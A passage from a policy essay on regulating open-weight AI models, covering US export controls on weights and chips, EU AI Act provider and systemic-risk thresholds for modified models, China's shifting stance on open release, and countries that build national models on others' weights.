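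Commerce could reply that distillation lets users extract much of a model's ability from its answers. The essay compares this with ordinary software, whose source code an engineer can reconstruct from the finished program with considerable work. Under the rules, giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States isn't an export, so the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a model's answers an export either. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, reported that a Fable customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, and warned that the precedent could extend to any company selling AI through the cloud.

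Model weights probably count as technology in the legal sense, so sending unpublished weights abroad looks much more like an export than answering a question does. But the export rules exempt software already widely available to the public. The government can therefore try to use the rules to restrict access to a closed model it considers dangerous, but they barely apply to an equally dangerous model that anybody can download.

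An earlier control had the same gap. In January 2025 the Biden administration required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but left out open-weight models, according to Perkins Coie. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May. Extending the rule to open weights would have covered few of the models then available, and some later models would also have fallen below the limit. Training Kimi K2.5's base model took roughly a seventeenth of the limit, and even Composer 2.5, with all of Cursor's extra training, reached less than 40% of it.

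### What the law can reach before and after publication

Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The answer depends on what the ban covers, because each measure acts on different people:

| Measure | When it acts | Whom it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing | Before publication | Developers under the government's authority | Foreign developers who publish elsewhere |
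| Export controls on weights | Before publication | Anyone sending a private copy abroad | Weights already public |
| Export controls on chips | Before and during training | Chip sellers and data centres | Chips already delivered, and chips made in China |
| Rules for hosting companies | After publication | Hosts and their customers | Private copies and hosts abroad |
| Bans on use | After publication | Businesses and public agencies | Criminals and people in other countries |

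A government can easily enforce a ban on use against a bank, but the ban would do almost nothing to stop a ransomware gang. An essay in Just Security argues that export controls on open-source models would probably be porous as well, and that governments should choose how each model is released according to its risk. An article in Tech Policy Press argues against banning open models, but also against exempting them from duties to reduce risk. Under either approach, a government has to act before publication, while there is still only one developer to deal with.

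In the United States, a licensing scheme for weights could also conflict with constitutional free speech protections. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but would build those protections into any licensing scheme. The government has made planning harder by keeping its August framework for advanced models secret. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the government still hadn't published the text in mid-October, so it was unclear which models the framework covered.

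Once a model's weights are published, hosting companies are probably the most useful place to act. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends dropping export controls that don't work and paying more attention to the firms that provide access to models. Most users of the largest open-weight models rent access, so hosts could check identities and look for attacks. However, no host stopped Epoch's Firefox work. Strict rules in one country would also push some attackers to hosts elsewhere, and others would run a model privately.

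In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious candidate because few companies make the best ones and, unlike weights, they are physical objects that nobody can copy in seconds. Under an American rule in force since 19 November, suppliers need a licence for advanced chips used in data centres abroad that provide "significant" computing to companies based in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also adds licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that buyers there will pass chips on, though it exempts many American-owned customers.

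Chip controls come too late to stop GLM-5.3, but they could delay its successors and so give defenders a longer head start next time. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas chips.

Graylin and Rosenwasser think this approach has already failed, because the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed during three years of chip controls. The controls didn't keep China far behind, but they may still have had an effect, since the gap might have narrowed faster without them. Just Security published a more moderate judgement, that export controls may gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI. People trying to patch software before the next open-weight release need that time.

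Restrictions on Chinese models would hurt American users less if good domestic models were available. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving the leading labs the protection from competition law (a "safe harbor") that they want so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. In return, each lab that claims this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models pass independent risk evaluations.

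The proposal puts tests before publication and gives start-ups a release date to plan around, but it can't make developers in other countries hold anything back, and a lab that doesn't need the protection could ignore it. The labs would also have a reason to meet the schedule with the weakest models that count as "capable", so the scheme's usefulness would depend largely on how that word is defined.

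### Modified models under EU law

A government that regulates open weights also has to decide who is responsible for a model after someone modifies it. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the legal provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original. Its duties then cover the changes it made.

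Cursor's work on Composer 2 took about three times as much computing as the Kimi K2.5 base:

3 ÷ ⅓ = 9 times the threshold

Cursor would therefore count as a provider if it offers Composer 2 in the EU. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, also presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total. Composer 2 took:

5.8 × 10²⁴ + 1.7 × 10²⁵ = 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations

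Kimi K2.5's base is below that line and Composer 2 is above it, so Cursor would probably have duties that Moonshot did not. These include risk assessment, adversarial testing and reporting serious incidents. The Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026.

This is a sensible result for Cursor, which had the money and staff to comply and had changed the model heavily. The rule works less well for small modifications. A third of the compute used to train Kimi K2.5's base is 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 1.3 million hours on an H100 chip. At $2 an hour, somebody could spend up to $2.7 million on changing the model without becoming its provider. Removing a model's refusals costs far less. The threshold measures how much computation went into a change, which is only loosely related to how dangerous the result is. A lower threshold would cover more of the dangerous changes,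 but also the harmless changes of thousands of hobbyists and small companies.

The AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some of its paperwork, but they must still follow its copyright rules and publish a summary of their training data. Kimi K3 probably doesn't qualify for the exemption, because its licence limits commercial use. Models with systemic risk don't qualify either, so open release reduces a developer's obligations mainly for models well below the frontier, which is roughly what supporters of testing want. If a developer outside Europe ignores the rules, the Commission can fine it or restrict its business in the EU, but neither step will remove copies that Europeans have already downloaded.

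### China's support for openness, and its limits

Chinese developers publish most of the strongest open-weight models, so the Chinese government has more influence than the US government or the EU over whether restriction can hold. It already requires public AI services to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before release, and developers had registered more than 700 models by the end of 2025, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, has no doubt that the government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. He concludes that officials did not see the releases of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk, since the government allowed them.

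At a conference in Shanghai in July, President Xi Jinping said that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster thinks some observers read too much into this line when they took it as a commitment to open weights. The phrase goes back to a 2017 plan, written before today's language models existed, and Xi's next point was that AI must remain secure and controllable. Webster thinks the government wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them.

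Open release has served China well by putting Chinese models into companies' software around the world, helping start-ups attract investors and staff, and undercutting expensive American services. Webster gives another reason for Chinese developers to publish weights. A company short of chips struggles to serve its customers while training its next model, and publishing the weights lets customers run the model on chips they find themselves. American chip controls may therefore both slow Chinese developers and give them more reason to publish their models.

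China showed signs of tightening control even before Xi spoke. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report from 8 July in The Straits Times, described meetings where officials and companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including open ones. Any limits might apply only to future models. One source said officials also discussed making it an offence under the national security law to leak private AI technology. In May, Chinese legal experts had proposed three tiers for open-source AI. Developers of basic tools would only have to file a notice, more advanced technology would go through a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would be kept off public download sites or inside China.

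Keeping a downloadable model inside China would be difficult, because one person could copy the file to a server abroad. A government that wanted to keep its most capable models in the country would probably have to stop their publication altogether.

In October, Beijing announced draft export controls that could mark a shift away from its long support for open weights, according to *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* from CNAS, a Washington think tank. The draft controls had not stopped open releases by early November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

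Officials' motives matter for predicting what they will do. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a crackdown, since the state already watches the platforms they would have to use to organise, but he thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests could lead to one. The case for control has probably become stronger since he wrote in mid-August, because Z.ai has published GLM-5.3's weights and the October attacks have taken place. But the July meetings were also about keeping a valuable technology at home. A government with that aim might block a harmless but commercially important model and allow a more dangerous one that is already out of date.

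### Countries that build on other people's weights

Many governments outside the United States and China now build national AI models on weights that somebody else published. Singapore's national model, for example, builds on Qwen. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions, including 50 language models. Developers disclosed how they built 40 of these language models. They built 17 from scratch, 19 on an existing open-weight model, and four using both approaches, so more than half of the 40 rely at least partly on existing weights.

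If Chinese developers stopped publishing, these countries would keep the models they had already downloaded. They would notice little at first, then gradually fall behind.

Raschka's figures allow a rough estimate of how far countries that depend on open weights would fall behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a level that closed models had reached on about 1 September 2026. If American developers kept publishing 175 days behind the frontier, as Amazon did with Ergo, they would match K3.1 Pro in late February 2027. Those countries would get no better model until then, and afterwards would be about six months behind the frontier at each release instead of two or three.

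That is a tolerable loss for a government that wants a model to translate documents. The loss would be larger if Amazon also stopped publishing, or if American models cost more to run. It would also weaken the government's bargaining position, because a country that can choose between suppliers on both sides doesn't have to accept either side's terms. Jaipragas (2026) argues in *Open or closed AI?* that small states such as Singapore should avoid picking a side early, because both powers have shown that they might cut off foreigners.

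Adopting Chinese weights still leaves a country partly dependent on others. CFG, a European think tank, warns that Europe would only swap one dependency for another by adopting them uncritically. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's approach to Huawei's in telecoms, with free weights attracting customers for the paid services around them. A country can partly protect itself by keeping its own copies, renting chips from more than one supplier, and preserving its training data and tests so that it can move to another base model. These precautions cost far less than training a frontier model, but they don't help if nobody publishes a good new base model.

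If Chinese developers turned to closed models, defenders against cyberattacks would benefit because attackers who rely on open weights would fall further behind too. A hospital's software suppliers, for example, would have about three more months to fix flaws in their products, but the hospital would be left with an older model.
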